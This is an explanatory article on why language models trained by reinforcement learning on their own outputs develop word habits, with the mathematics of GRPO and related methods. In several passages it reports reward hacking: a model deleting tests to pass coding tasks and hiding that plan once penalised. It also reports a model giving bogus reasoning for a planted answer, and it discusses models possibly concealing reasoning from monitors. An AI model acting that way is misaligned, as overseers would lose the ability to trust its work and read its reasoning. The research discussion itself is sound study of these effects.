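# Self-reinforcing word habits in language models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs

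## How a language model is trained on its own writing

As DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero to solve mathematics and programming problems, the model began to use the word "wait" more often in its written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

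A token habit is a word or phrase that a model uses far more often than its starting model did, or than ordinary text does. Examples include "wait" and, in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin". DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. These attempts are texts that the model itself wrote. One proposed explanation of token habits is that a word which happens to appear in successful attempts becomes more likely, so it appears more often and gains again from the next round of successes.

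### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat this process as a chain of choices, in which a policy selects each token based on the question and everything written since. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that turns a text into probabilities. The model learns its initial probabilities in pretraining, a long stage of predicting the next token in existing text, mostly from the web.

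Because a language model samples each token at random, it will usually write two different solutions if it attempts the same problem twice. If the policy gives "wait" a 2% probability at the end of a line of algebra, about one attempt in fifty will have the word there by chance. Reinforcement learning acts on these chance differences as well as on more important ones, such as whether a step is correct.

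### One training step

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The current model attempts it eight times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose four rollouts succeed. The average score is 0.5, and a rollout's advantage is its own score minus that average: +0.5 for each success, −0.5 for each failure. The update then makes the tokens of the successful rollouts more probable and those of the failed rollouts less probable. In symbols, for a group of G rollouts, the direction of the update is

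$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

Here q is the problem, o with the subscripts i and t is the t-th token of rollout i, and π is the policy, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers θ. The term with the ∇ sign is the change in those numbers that would make that token more probable at that place. The advantage A has a subscript only for the rollout, so every token in a rollout has the same advantage. In a successful rollout of 2,000 tokens, each token gets +0.5, including those in the step that solved the problem, the commas, and any "wait".

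If "wait" appears once in three of the successes and once in one of the failures, the pushes on those four occurrences add up to 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1, before the division by eight. The sum is the same whether the word led the model to catch an error or just happened to be there.

Scoring a rollout against others on the same problem is fairly recent in language models. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how well an unfinished text is likely to turn out, which in principle allows a different advantage for each token. The second model is usually about as large as the first, and it is hard to train well because the reward normally arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the group's average and gives every token in the rollout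 the same advantage. The paper also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, so tokens in different steps can have different advantages.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is closely related to GRPO and compares each rollout's score with the average score of the others. In the experiments in *Back to Basics* (2024), RLOO consistently did better than PPO at training language models on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups RLOO with GRPO because both build their baseline from several answers to one prompt. The practical difference is that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how much they vary. The advantages for groups of eight are as follows.

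| Successes in eight | Score minus average (success / failure) | RLOO (success / failure) | GRPO (success / failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the RLOO figures are always the simple differences multiplied by G/(G−1), here 8/7, a factor that a change in training step size can absorb. They also show that an even split between success and failure produces the largest update, while a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail produces none and so cannot strengthen or weaken a word. From the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight produce no update.

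In the top row of the table, where a single rollout in eight succeeds, every token in that rollout gets a strong push upwards, including any odd phrase that no other rollout contains. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to problems that are very hard or very easy. They also object to dividing by the length of each rollout, as GRPO does in *DeepSeekMath*, because each token in a long failed attempt then gets a smaller push downwards than each token in a short one. A word that turns up mainly in long failures is therefore penalised less than one that turns up mainly in short ones. Dr. GRPO, the corrected version by Liu and colleagues, drops both divisions.

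### Where the score comes from

DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, and set no other condition on the reasoning. Under this outcome-only reward, the score does not depend directly on the wording of the reasoning, so any link between "wait" and the score must come from the answers.

For the many tasks that have no such checker, developers train a reward model, a second language model that scores responses. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one. DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge. A reward model's score depends on the wording of a response, and it may favor words that nobody intended to reward. A word can then spread because it raises the score, even without chance or a feedback loop.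 OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for playful style that gave higher scores to responses with creature words. DeepSeek saw a broader version of the problem when it trained a model with its helpfulness reward. The scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

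Developers can also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is then the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. In the per-token form used with PPO, each token costs β times the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. If "wait" has gone from 1% to 10% at some place in the text, that logarithm is about 2.3. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the word would cost roughly 0.09 each time, where a correct answer earns 1. With β at 0.001, the value for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it would cost about 0.002. (GRPO computes the penalty a little differently, but the sizes are similar.)

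DeepSeek weakened this penalty further by replacing the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. Any habit that had formed by then became part of the reference, so keeping it was no longer penalized. Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out. They argue that it exists to keep a policy within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker has no such limit. This is sensible for getting correct answers, but it also removes the only term in the objective that would discourage a pointless change of vocabulary.

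### What comes before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is rarely the only stage after pretraining. Another is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given texts token by token. In the update above, this means every token of every example has a weight of +1, and there are no failed outputs with negative weights to make their tokens less likely. A word that is common in the examples therefore becomes common in the model's output.

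Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces how the order of training stages has changed. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. Developers kept reinforcement learning because models trained with fine-tuning alone do less well, a common finding reported in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). By late 2024, an open recipe such as Tülu 3 used about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them written by other models. Several 2026 recipes, including those for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, train a set of specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match the specialists on text that the final model writes itself.

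DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in two rounds, each consisting of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. For the first round, it collected correct and readable solutions from R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them in a more conversational style, and fine-tuned a base model on the result. After applying reinforcement learning, it collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from that model and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. For the second round, it went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on the combined set, and applied reinforcement learning again.

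The rewriting changed the model's vocabulary. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek attributes the livelier manner mainly to its own engineering. Someone who compared only R1 with its base model might have wrongly attributed the habit to reinforcement learning, when it came from the fine-tuning examples.

### Why the training forms a loop

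In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model learns from rollouts that its current version has just produced. The alternative is to sample texts once from the initial model and train on those. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two by fine-tuning a small model on its own correct solutions. Fresh and stored samples gave similar results early on, when the model still resembled the initial one, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later.

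When a language model trains on fresh samples of its own writing, the share of training texts containing a word such as "wait" changes with how often the model uses it, whereas in a fixed dataset that share stays the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 512 rollouts at each step, 16 for each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. If 2% of rollouts contain a word, it appears in about ten of the 512. If updates double the word's frequency, it appears in about twenty, which gives it twice as many chances to appear in both successful and failed rollouts. This feedback loop alone therefore does not determine whether a word becomes more or less common.

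In practice, the version of the model that wrote the text can be several updates older than the version being trained on it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, updating the model once on each, so the model had already changed fifteen times before it trained on the last portion. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, describe the same arrangement as standard in GRPO. They found that more updates per batch speed up any change already under way in the spread of the model's probabilities. This includes entropy collapse, a steep fall in that spread after which the model nearly always makes the same choices. The delay between writing and training is short compared with a run of thousands of steps, and the feedback loop continues despite it.

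### What the evidence has to settle

Whether reinforcement learning made R1-Zero use "wait" more often is less clear than DeepSeek's chart suggests. Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 mathematics problems and found "wait" and "aha" in some of its answers, before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of a rollout at step 8,200, and responses became much longer at about the time the word spiked. Longer responses have room for more of every word, so a convincing case needs the rate per thousand tokens as well as the count, and the base model's rate for comparison.

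Even if the habit did grow, feedback may not have been the cause. Use of the word would also increase if the reward model scored it highly or if it made correct answers more likely. Fine-tuning between two released versions could have the same effect. Distinguishing these causes requires a record of the individual training stages or, better, a training run that removes the feedback loop and changes nothing else.

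DeepSeek took the spread of "wait" as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero did reflect more often than its base model, but that answers containing such reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains why a model might learn words that do nothing: training reinforces text that went along with reward, whether or not the text contributed to it. A word can therefore correlate with success whether or not it helps. The direct test is to remove the word and see whether the answers get worse.

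## The proposed explanation and its rivals

In the 2025 essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that reasoning traces trained by reinforcement learning will often contain many tokens that do nothing for the model. Biddulph once assumed that every token would help the model reach its answer, but several experiments prompted a change of mind. In one, Anthropic put the expected answer to a multiple-choice question into a model's prompt, and the model gave that answer with bogus reasoning to justify it.

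Biddulph argues that the training procedure is crude because no step works out which part of an attempt earned the score. He compares it to evolution, which wired the retina backwards and left animals with vestigial organs. Similarly, a pattern of reasoning that accompanied reward can persist because updates strengthened it and nothing has weakened it since.

Biddulph therefore proposes that anyone reading a trace ask why traces like it were associated with high reward during training. Unlike asking how the text helps the model reach its answer, this question doesn't assume that the text helps.

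The text may also have been useful earlier in training. A language model produces each token in one run of the network, called a forward pass. At first, a model may need to write out a rule before it can apply it. Later, it may be able to apply the rule within a single forward pass. A trace that states the rule then gets no more reward than one that omits it, so training no longer favors stating the rule but doesn't discourage it either. Biddulph works through this case with a model that learns a hidden rule for approving loans.

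In a stranger example, OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests. When OpenAI penalized traces that mentioned this trick, the model began to write long, apparently sincere attempts at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph at first suspected that the long text contained a hidden code, but the essay offers a simpler explanation, which Biddulph labels as speculation. Early in training, the model probably deleted tests only after a real attempt had failed. The penalty then eliminated traces that mentioned the plan, so the rewarded traces were mostly long attempts that ended in a vague phrase and a deletion, and the model kept writing the attempts after they had stopped serving any purpose.

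One reader of the essay doubted that useless text would survive if developers rewarded only outcomes, penalized length heavily and tested the model on familiar tasks. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but warned that the penalty might also push the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens. This limits the argument, because a length penalty slightly lowers the model's reward each time a useless word appears, while without one the word has almost no effect on reward. Another reader pointed out that a model cannot do a 20-line proof in one forward pass. Biddulph replied that it might manage five lines at a time and still write out all 20.

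### Lucky socks

The reasoning traces of o3, an OpenAI model, include strange strings such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow", sometimes with the same word repeated many times. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, sets out six possible causes of such language. One is what 1a3orn calls the spandrel hypothesis, after the term in evolutionary biology for a feature that arose as a by-product of something else.

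1a3orn's analogy is an athlete who realizes they wore the same red socks in several important wins, and wears them to every important game afterwards. This may be superstition, but it takes little effort, and the athlete cannot be sure that the socks make no difference. A training update is much less selective than an athlete's reflection, since it raises the probability of everything in a successful rollout. Suppose that in several successful attempts at a hard problem, the model reasons well and then needlessly repeats a word. The update makes both the good reasoning and the repetition more likely. Because each token's probability depends on the text before it, the repetition becomes more likely after that kind of reasoning in particular.

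This is the simplest form of the hitchhiker argument. Unlike in Biddulph's loan case, the repeated word was never useful, even at the beginning.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow a comparison from animal breeding. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The paper's other example, the long-tailed widowbird, fits less well. When the biologist Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails by gluing on feathers, those males mated more successfully. The paper notes that the longer tails did not seem to affect other tasks, such as holding a territory. But if females choose males for their tails, the tail itself is rewarded. That makes it more like OpenAI's goblins, where the reward model gave higher scores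 to creature words, than like a word that merely accompanies a correct answer.

### Five other causes

1a3orn's other five causes can operate alongside hitchhiking and alongside one another.

The most popular idea is that the model is developing a more efficient language. In one trace, o3 wrote "watchers" for the people who might be reading its reasoning. If many words take on such special senses, the text could become unreadable to people while working better for the model. A commenter called MattN argued that even ordinary wording could carry private meanings. A model that chooses among "firm", "robust", "sound" and five other adjectives for a plan passes three bits of information to its later tokens. 1a3orn answered that these adjectives already differ in meaning, so a model that knows English would find it easier to use those differences than to build a private code on top of them. 1a3orn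 also cited work in which researchers struggled to teach models to reason in hidden codes.

Odd words might instead help a model move past a failed approach, much as a walk can help a person who is stuck. The model can only write more tokens, but several hundred tokens of filler would push the failed approach further back in the text, where it may have less influence on what comes next. In one trace, the model repeats "vantage" and "escalate" many times, writes that it is going insane, and then returns to the question. If such breakdowns make a fresh approach more likely, training will reward them. Another commenter, Adele Lopez, silently chants "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind, and suggested that particular tokens might do something similar for a model.

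A more worrying possibility is that the model deliberately writes strangely so that people cannot follow its reasoning. 1a3orn finds this implausible unless developers train the model based on what its reasoning trace contains, because otherwise training does not penalize readable reasoning.

The models' language may also just drift. The speech of people isolated on an island for four centuries would change, but it would not necessarily suit the island any better than before.

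Finally, two learned routines may conflict. 1a3orn compares this to a distracted person who puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. People can usually keep their verbal mix-ups to themselves, but a model's appear in the tokens it produces.

The table sets out what to expect under each cause. An asterisk marks an inference from the mechanism where 1a3orn makes no specific prediction.

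| Cause | Effect of removing the words | Where the words occur | Large blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking (spandrel) | Little or no loss | After the kind of reasoning they accompanied in successful rollouts | Not expected |
| More efficient language | Large loss | Throughout the reasoning* | Not expected |
| Clearing the context | Some loss, or a lower chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds | On long problems where the model is stuck; less often in models that can use tools | Yes |
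| Deliberate concealment | Large loss if the words carry the hidden reasoning, little if they are only cover* | Where a person is likely to check the trace; rarely in models trained only on mathematics | No clear expectation* |
| Random drift | No loss if ordinary English takes their place | Anywhere* | No clear expectation* |
| Conflicting routines | Little loss* | On unusual questions, such as two hard topics in one | No clear expectation* |

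1a3orn adds a statistical check for the efficient-language hypothesis. In human languages, a word's frequency falls regularly with its rank, following the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, so a few words are very common and most are rare. If the model has its own working language, that language should probably follow the law too, whereas spandrels and context-clearing filler would not have to. If conflicting routines cause the odd language, 1a3orn expects it not to increase much during training, because practice should teach the model to resolve the conflict.

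Some of these predictions distinguish between the explanations less well than they seem to. Large blocks, which are meant to be evidence of context clearing, could also be a spandrel. 1a3orn's example of a spandrel is a model that repeats itself, and if training reinforces long repetitions by accident, those will also come in blocks. The difference between "little or no loss" and "some loss" is also small, so an experimenter would need a large sample of problems to detect it.

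*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the safety research organization Apollo Research and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, says that qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of why traits spread during training. It offers a way to measure the training pressures behind those traits. 1a3orn's essay is a good example of a qualitative argument, and its main value is that it ties each explanation to something an experimenter could check.

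### Random drift and hitchhiking

Random drift and hitchhiking are easy to confuse because in both cases the odd word does not improve the model's score. Hitchhiking requires the word to appear more often in rollouts that score well, even though it does not cause the higher scores. Drift requires no such correlation and can make the word more or less frequent.

GRPO and RLOO compare attempts at the same problem, so a word gains nothing just from being common on easy problems. It has to be more common in the better attempts at a given problem, for instance because it tends to follow a careful style of reasoning that also produces correct answers.

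Luck can briefly produce a similar pattern. Suppose ten rollouts in a batch contain a word, half of all attempts at every problem succeed, and the word has no connection with success. About one time in six, seven or more of the ten rollouts will succeed, and the update will tend to favor the word. It will tend to work against the word when three or fewer succeed, which is equally likely. 1a3orn's lucky socks begin with this sort of accident. A researcher would have to check whether the link with success persists from batch to batch while the word is spreading to tell a hitchhiker from a drifting word.

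The usual terms do not distinguish between the causes of a word becoming more common. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it and training, on balance, makes outputs with that trait more or less likely. This definition includes both words that drifted upwards and words that help the model reach correct answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses "language drift" for any departure from human language, whatever its cause, so the term also covers hitchhikers.

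Sullivan and Koller prove that if the reward depends only on the final answer, a model's reasoning can move any distance from human language without losing reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of texts. They note that the proof shows only that reinforcement learning allows the language to change, not that it will change. They propose that the cause is the novelty of the task. On a task that the starting model can already do, training needs only to bring out existing behavior. On a new kind of task, the model has to find new behavior, and new ways of writing may come with it. An odd phrase that spreads because it happened to accompany a newly found solution is a hitchhiker. Sullivan and Koller therefore expect more drift on novel tasks.

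There is disagreement about whether keeping a model to ordinary language reduces its performance. 1a3orn reasons that if drift fully explained the odd language, penalizing it would not reduce performance at all, and believes that such penalties do reduce it somewhat. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. However, their measure of drift includes the final answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that gives the correct answer more reliably than human writers would counts as having drifted even if it reasons in plain English. The proof therefore does not show that odd words increase reward.

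Drift also makes removal tests harder to interpret. On 1a3orn's island, people use the new words to say what they used to say with the old ones. If "overshadow" has replaced "override" in a model's reasoning, deleting "overshadow" could damage the reasoning as much as deleting "override" would have. The better test of drift is to replace the new word with the ordinary one and see whether anything changes.

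A commenter called emanuelr thought drift unlikely because training usually penalizes movement away from the starting model. That would be a good objection if the penalty were strong, but DeepSeek did not use a strong one for R1-Zero.

### When a useless word becomes useful

In the comments on 1a3orn's essay, a researcher who posts as Jozdien defended a version of the spandrel hypothesis in which the odd words still have some use. In this account, the words' meaning contributes nothing, but training has tied them to successful attempts and the model has come to depend on them indirectly, perhaps because each extra token gives it another forward pass in which to compute. Jozdien expected that removing the words entirely would lower performance slightly.

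Bronson Schoen, who had read many such traces while working on the paper that supplied several of 1a3orn's examples, strongly agreed. Schoen guesses that accidents of training start these habits and that the model sometimes learns to use them later. Schoen also pointed to Meta's report on its Code World Model, a model for programming. Meta's researchers wrote that gibberish usually lowers reward and declines early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later when training reinforces some successful attempts that contain it.

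If the words help only by giving the model extra forward passes, any filler of the same length might work as well as "marinade" or "illusions". If the model has learned to compute at those particular tokens, other filler would work less well. Swapping the words could therefore help distinguish between these explanations, while deleting them could not. Jozdien noted that deletion also leaves the model with text unlike anything it normally writes, which could lower its performance slightly even if the words did nothing.

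1a3orn's essay ends with a similar history, in which a word might begin as a spandrel, spread further because it happens to clear the context, and eventually take on a role in the reasoning itself. Meanings can shift during training. OpenAI found that "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common in o3's traces as reinforcement learning went on, and increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model.

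Whether a word is useful or arbitrary may therefore change during training. If deleting a word from the finished model's traces lowers the model's accuracy, the model uses the word now, but the word may still have spread by accident. If deletion makes no difference, the word may have helped earlier, as in Biddulph's loan case. To show that a word spread as a hitchhiker, a researcher would need checkpoints from the period when its use was growing. The word would have to be more common in successful attempts at the same problem, and the model would have to do just as well without it.

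## What the mathematics predicts for a word that does no work

This kind of training reinforces every token in a single winning rollout, but its effects on a useless word cancel out over all the rollouts a model might write. Something else must therefore help the word spread.

### The update for one rollout

Training aims to increase the expected reward J. This is the sum of the rewards R of all possible rollouts o, each weighted by the probability that the policy π writes it:

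$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o)\,R(o)$$

The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so J rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o)\,R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)$$

This is an average over rollouts drawn from the policy, which means a program can estimate it by sampling a few. With step size η, one sampled rollout changes the model's adjustable numbers by

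$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})$$

Here b is a baseline, such as the average score of the group, and R − b is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its direction on average. The direction stays the same because the probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own rollouts is zero.

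The same fact determines what happens to a useless word. Suppose that at some point in the text the model either writes "wait" or doesn't, and that a single adjustable number z controls only this choice. Let p be the probability of the word and z its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The slope of the choice's log-probability with respect to z is then 1 − p when the word appears and −p when it doesn't, so a winning rollout raises z if it has the word and lowers z if it doesn't.

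Suppose p is 2% and half of all rollouts succeed, whether or not they contain the word. For simplicity, this example omits the baseline, so only successes count. Out of 10,000 rollouts, about 100 succeed with the word, and each pushes z up by 0.98, for a total of +98. About 4,900 succeed without it, and each pushes z down by 0.02, for a total of −98. The slogan about winning rollouts leaves out this second group, whose total cancels the first.

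In a real model no parameter affects only one word, but a version of the result still holds. If the chance of success is the same whichever token comes next, the average update from that position is zero for every parameter. The word's probability can still change, because updates from other positions change the same parameters.

Sampling can also separate cause from correlation. When many rollouts share the same text up to some point, the random choice between "wait" and another token works like the coin toss in a randomized trial. If the rollouts that continue with "wait" succeed more often, the word raises the success rate compared with the alternatives. A hitchhiker has no such effect, so its correlation with success must come from differences in the text before it.

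### A word that changes the success rate

Now suppose that rollouts succeed at rate s without the word and s + d with it. The average push on z becomes

$$p(1-p)(s+d)-(1-p)\,p\,s=p(1-p)\,d$$

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25d. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01d, or about 25 times smaller. The factor p represents the feedback loop, but it only multiplies d. If the word makes no difference to success, d is zero, so the whole expression is zero.

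The formula also predicts a slow start. With small steps and a constant benefit, a word that climbs from 1% to 50% spends almost half of that time getting from 1% to 2%, and then its growth looks sudden. The growth of "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero roughly fits this pattern. The formula predicts this curve for a useful word, so a late spike is not evidence that the word is useless.

Reflection, the company that trained the Beam model, has used a similar formula to forecast habits. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-odds L of a behavior that appears in a fraction π of rollouts change at the rate

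$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The quantity g is the gap in reward between rollouts with and without the behavior, measured in standard deviations within a group. The constant κη describes the training recipe. The factor of 2 appears because this version scores having the behavior and lacking it separately. Reflection measured π and g from a few dozen groups before reinforcement learning began, and fitted the constant on one completed run. The equation then predicted whether particular misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used these predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits such as template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting.

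The largest test checked a companion equation for the reward itself across 318 training runs. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains that Reflection observed, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. This is good support for the general approach but less direct evidence about individual words.

Under this formula, a behavior with g near zero stays at its starting frequency. But a positive g doesn't mean the behavior causes the higher reward. A word that merely tends to follow good reasoning has a positive g, just like a word that improves the reasoning.

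### Two wordings that succeed equally often

The cancellation result applies when the word has its own parameter. The outcome is different when one choice determines both the word and success. Suppose a model has three possible outputs: a success with the word (probability 0.4), a success without it (0.2) and a failure (0.4). Each success has a reward of 1, and the failure has a reward of 0. Each output has its own score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

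For this policy, the average push on an output's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward is 0.6, so the pushes are

- success with the word: 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.16
- success without it: 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.08
- failure: 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24

After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.469, 0.217 and 0.314. The ratio of successes with the word to successes without it rises from 2.00 to 2.17. Both kinds of success exceed the average reward by the same amount, but the model samples successes with the word twice as often, so they receive twice as large an update.

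With separate parameters for success and for the word, the same step gives 0.437, 0.219 and 0.344. Success becomes more likely, but the ratio of the first number to the second stays at 2.00.

A version of the three-way choice arises in a language model whenever several tokens could fill the same place. At the end of a line of algebra, "so" and "thus" might both lead to the right answer, while "perhaps" leads to a wrong one. If "so" starts out twice as common as "thus", training will make it even more common relative to "thus", even though it is no better.

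Geodesic, a research group that works on AI alignment, studied this kind of model in a post from July 2026. Its toy model has three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. When Geodesic followed the exact average update, whichever of the two started out more likely came to dominate. The proof is short. If a and b are the two best actions, r* is their reward and R̄ is the current average, then

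$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)\,(r^*-\bar R)$$

The first factor is positive if a starts ahead, and the second is positive as long as the model sometimes chooses the worse action. The ratio therefore grows, so a always stays ahead of b.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of this result but left open how far the more common option would eventually pull ahead. In the three-output example, that option takes over completely. The three pushes always add up to zero, so the sum of the scores never changes. If x and y are the scores of the two successful outputs, the difference between e⁻ˣ and e⁻ʸ, a quantity from the paper's proof, is also constant. Together, these two facts give the ratio between the two successful outputs' probabilities at any failure rate.

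| Failure rate | Successes with the word for each one without | Share of successes that contain the word |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 1% | 8.1 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 23 | 96% |

The word takes over slowly. With the plain update, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as many steps as the one before, so a real run might end long before the word replaces its rival. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the later steps larger, but the ratio between the two words goes through the same sequence of values.

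The effect favors whichever wording is already common, so it can entrench an odd word only after the word has become common in some other way. Suppose a model initially succeeds with the word in 1% of rollouts, succeeds without it in 59% and fails in 40%. After one training step of size 1, the word's share falls to about 0.94%, even though every rollout that contains it succeeds, because success without the word is reinforced much more strongly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how models lose alternative strategies during training, draws a similar conclusion from a more general model, in which training can push down correct but less general ways of expressing a solution.

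A word that is already common can become more common even if it slightly lowers the reward. In the original example, if the word lowers the reward for a success from 1 to 0.9, perhaps because of a length penalty, the average reward is 0.56. The push is +0.136 on the success with the word and +0.088 on the one without it, so the word still becomes more common. Geodesic found the same pattern with rewards of 0.8 and 1. A model that initially strongly favoured the 0.8 action learned that one first, then switched to the better one after enough further training. In the mathematical model, training always favours the highest-reward option eventually, so a length penalty would remove a useless word, but possibly not until late in training.

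### Why the proofs disagree

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) agrees with Geodesic. It shows that under GRPO, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so a small lead grows. But *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that an idealized form of GRPO keeps the ratio between correct solutions fixed. It finds the runaway effect instead in STaR, a method in which a model trains only on its own correct solutions.

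The disagreement comes from assumptions about how a change in parameters becomes a change in probabilities. In Geodesic's model, each action has its own score and training takes ordinary gradient steps, so the score of an action sampled half as often changes half as much. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the natural gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by the change in probabilities rather than in parameters. Two equally rewarded actions then grow in the same proportion, so their ratio stays constant. The resulting equation is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population according to their fitness.

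A language model fits neither case exactly. It has no separate score for each complete solution, and an update to one solution also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* accounts for this in its equation for a single solution's probability, which adds up the effects of all the sampled solutions, each weighted by how strongly an update to it affects the solution in question.

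Suppose two correct solutions are identical except that one contains a useless "wait". Nearly everything that makes one more likely does the same for the other, so a success for either helps both and their ratio should barely change. That is close to the case with separate parameters. If the word instead marks the start of a different method, the two solutions have less in common, and the more frequent one can pull further ahead. The rich-get-richer effect should therefore be stronger for phrases that introduce a whole approach than for stray words inside one.

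Geodesic is clear that its toy models "definitely aren't proof" that language models will behave in the same way. It notes that the exact dynamics depend on the softmax setup, and that the model has only one task and three actions. (GRPO may also have a bias of its own: Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found on a simple choice problem that it leaned towards options that were more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.)

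### Luck

Even when the average push is zero, the push from a single group of rollouts often isn't. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and two of the eight contain a useless word. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Of the 28 ways to place the word in two rollouts, six (21%) put it in two successes, so the pushes on its occurrences add up to +2. Another six put it in two failures, for a total of −2, and the remaining sixteen put it in one of each, for a total of 0.

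Over many groups these accidents only partly cancel. If the word's frequency stays about the same, its typical distance from its starting log-odds grows with the square root of the number of groups, so after 100 groups it is about ten times what it was after one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The noise in each update is proportional to the learning rate and shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving it by enlarging the group takes four times as many rollouts per group.

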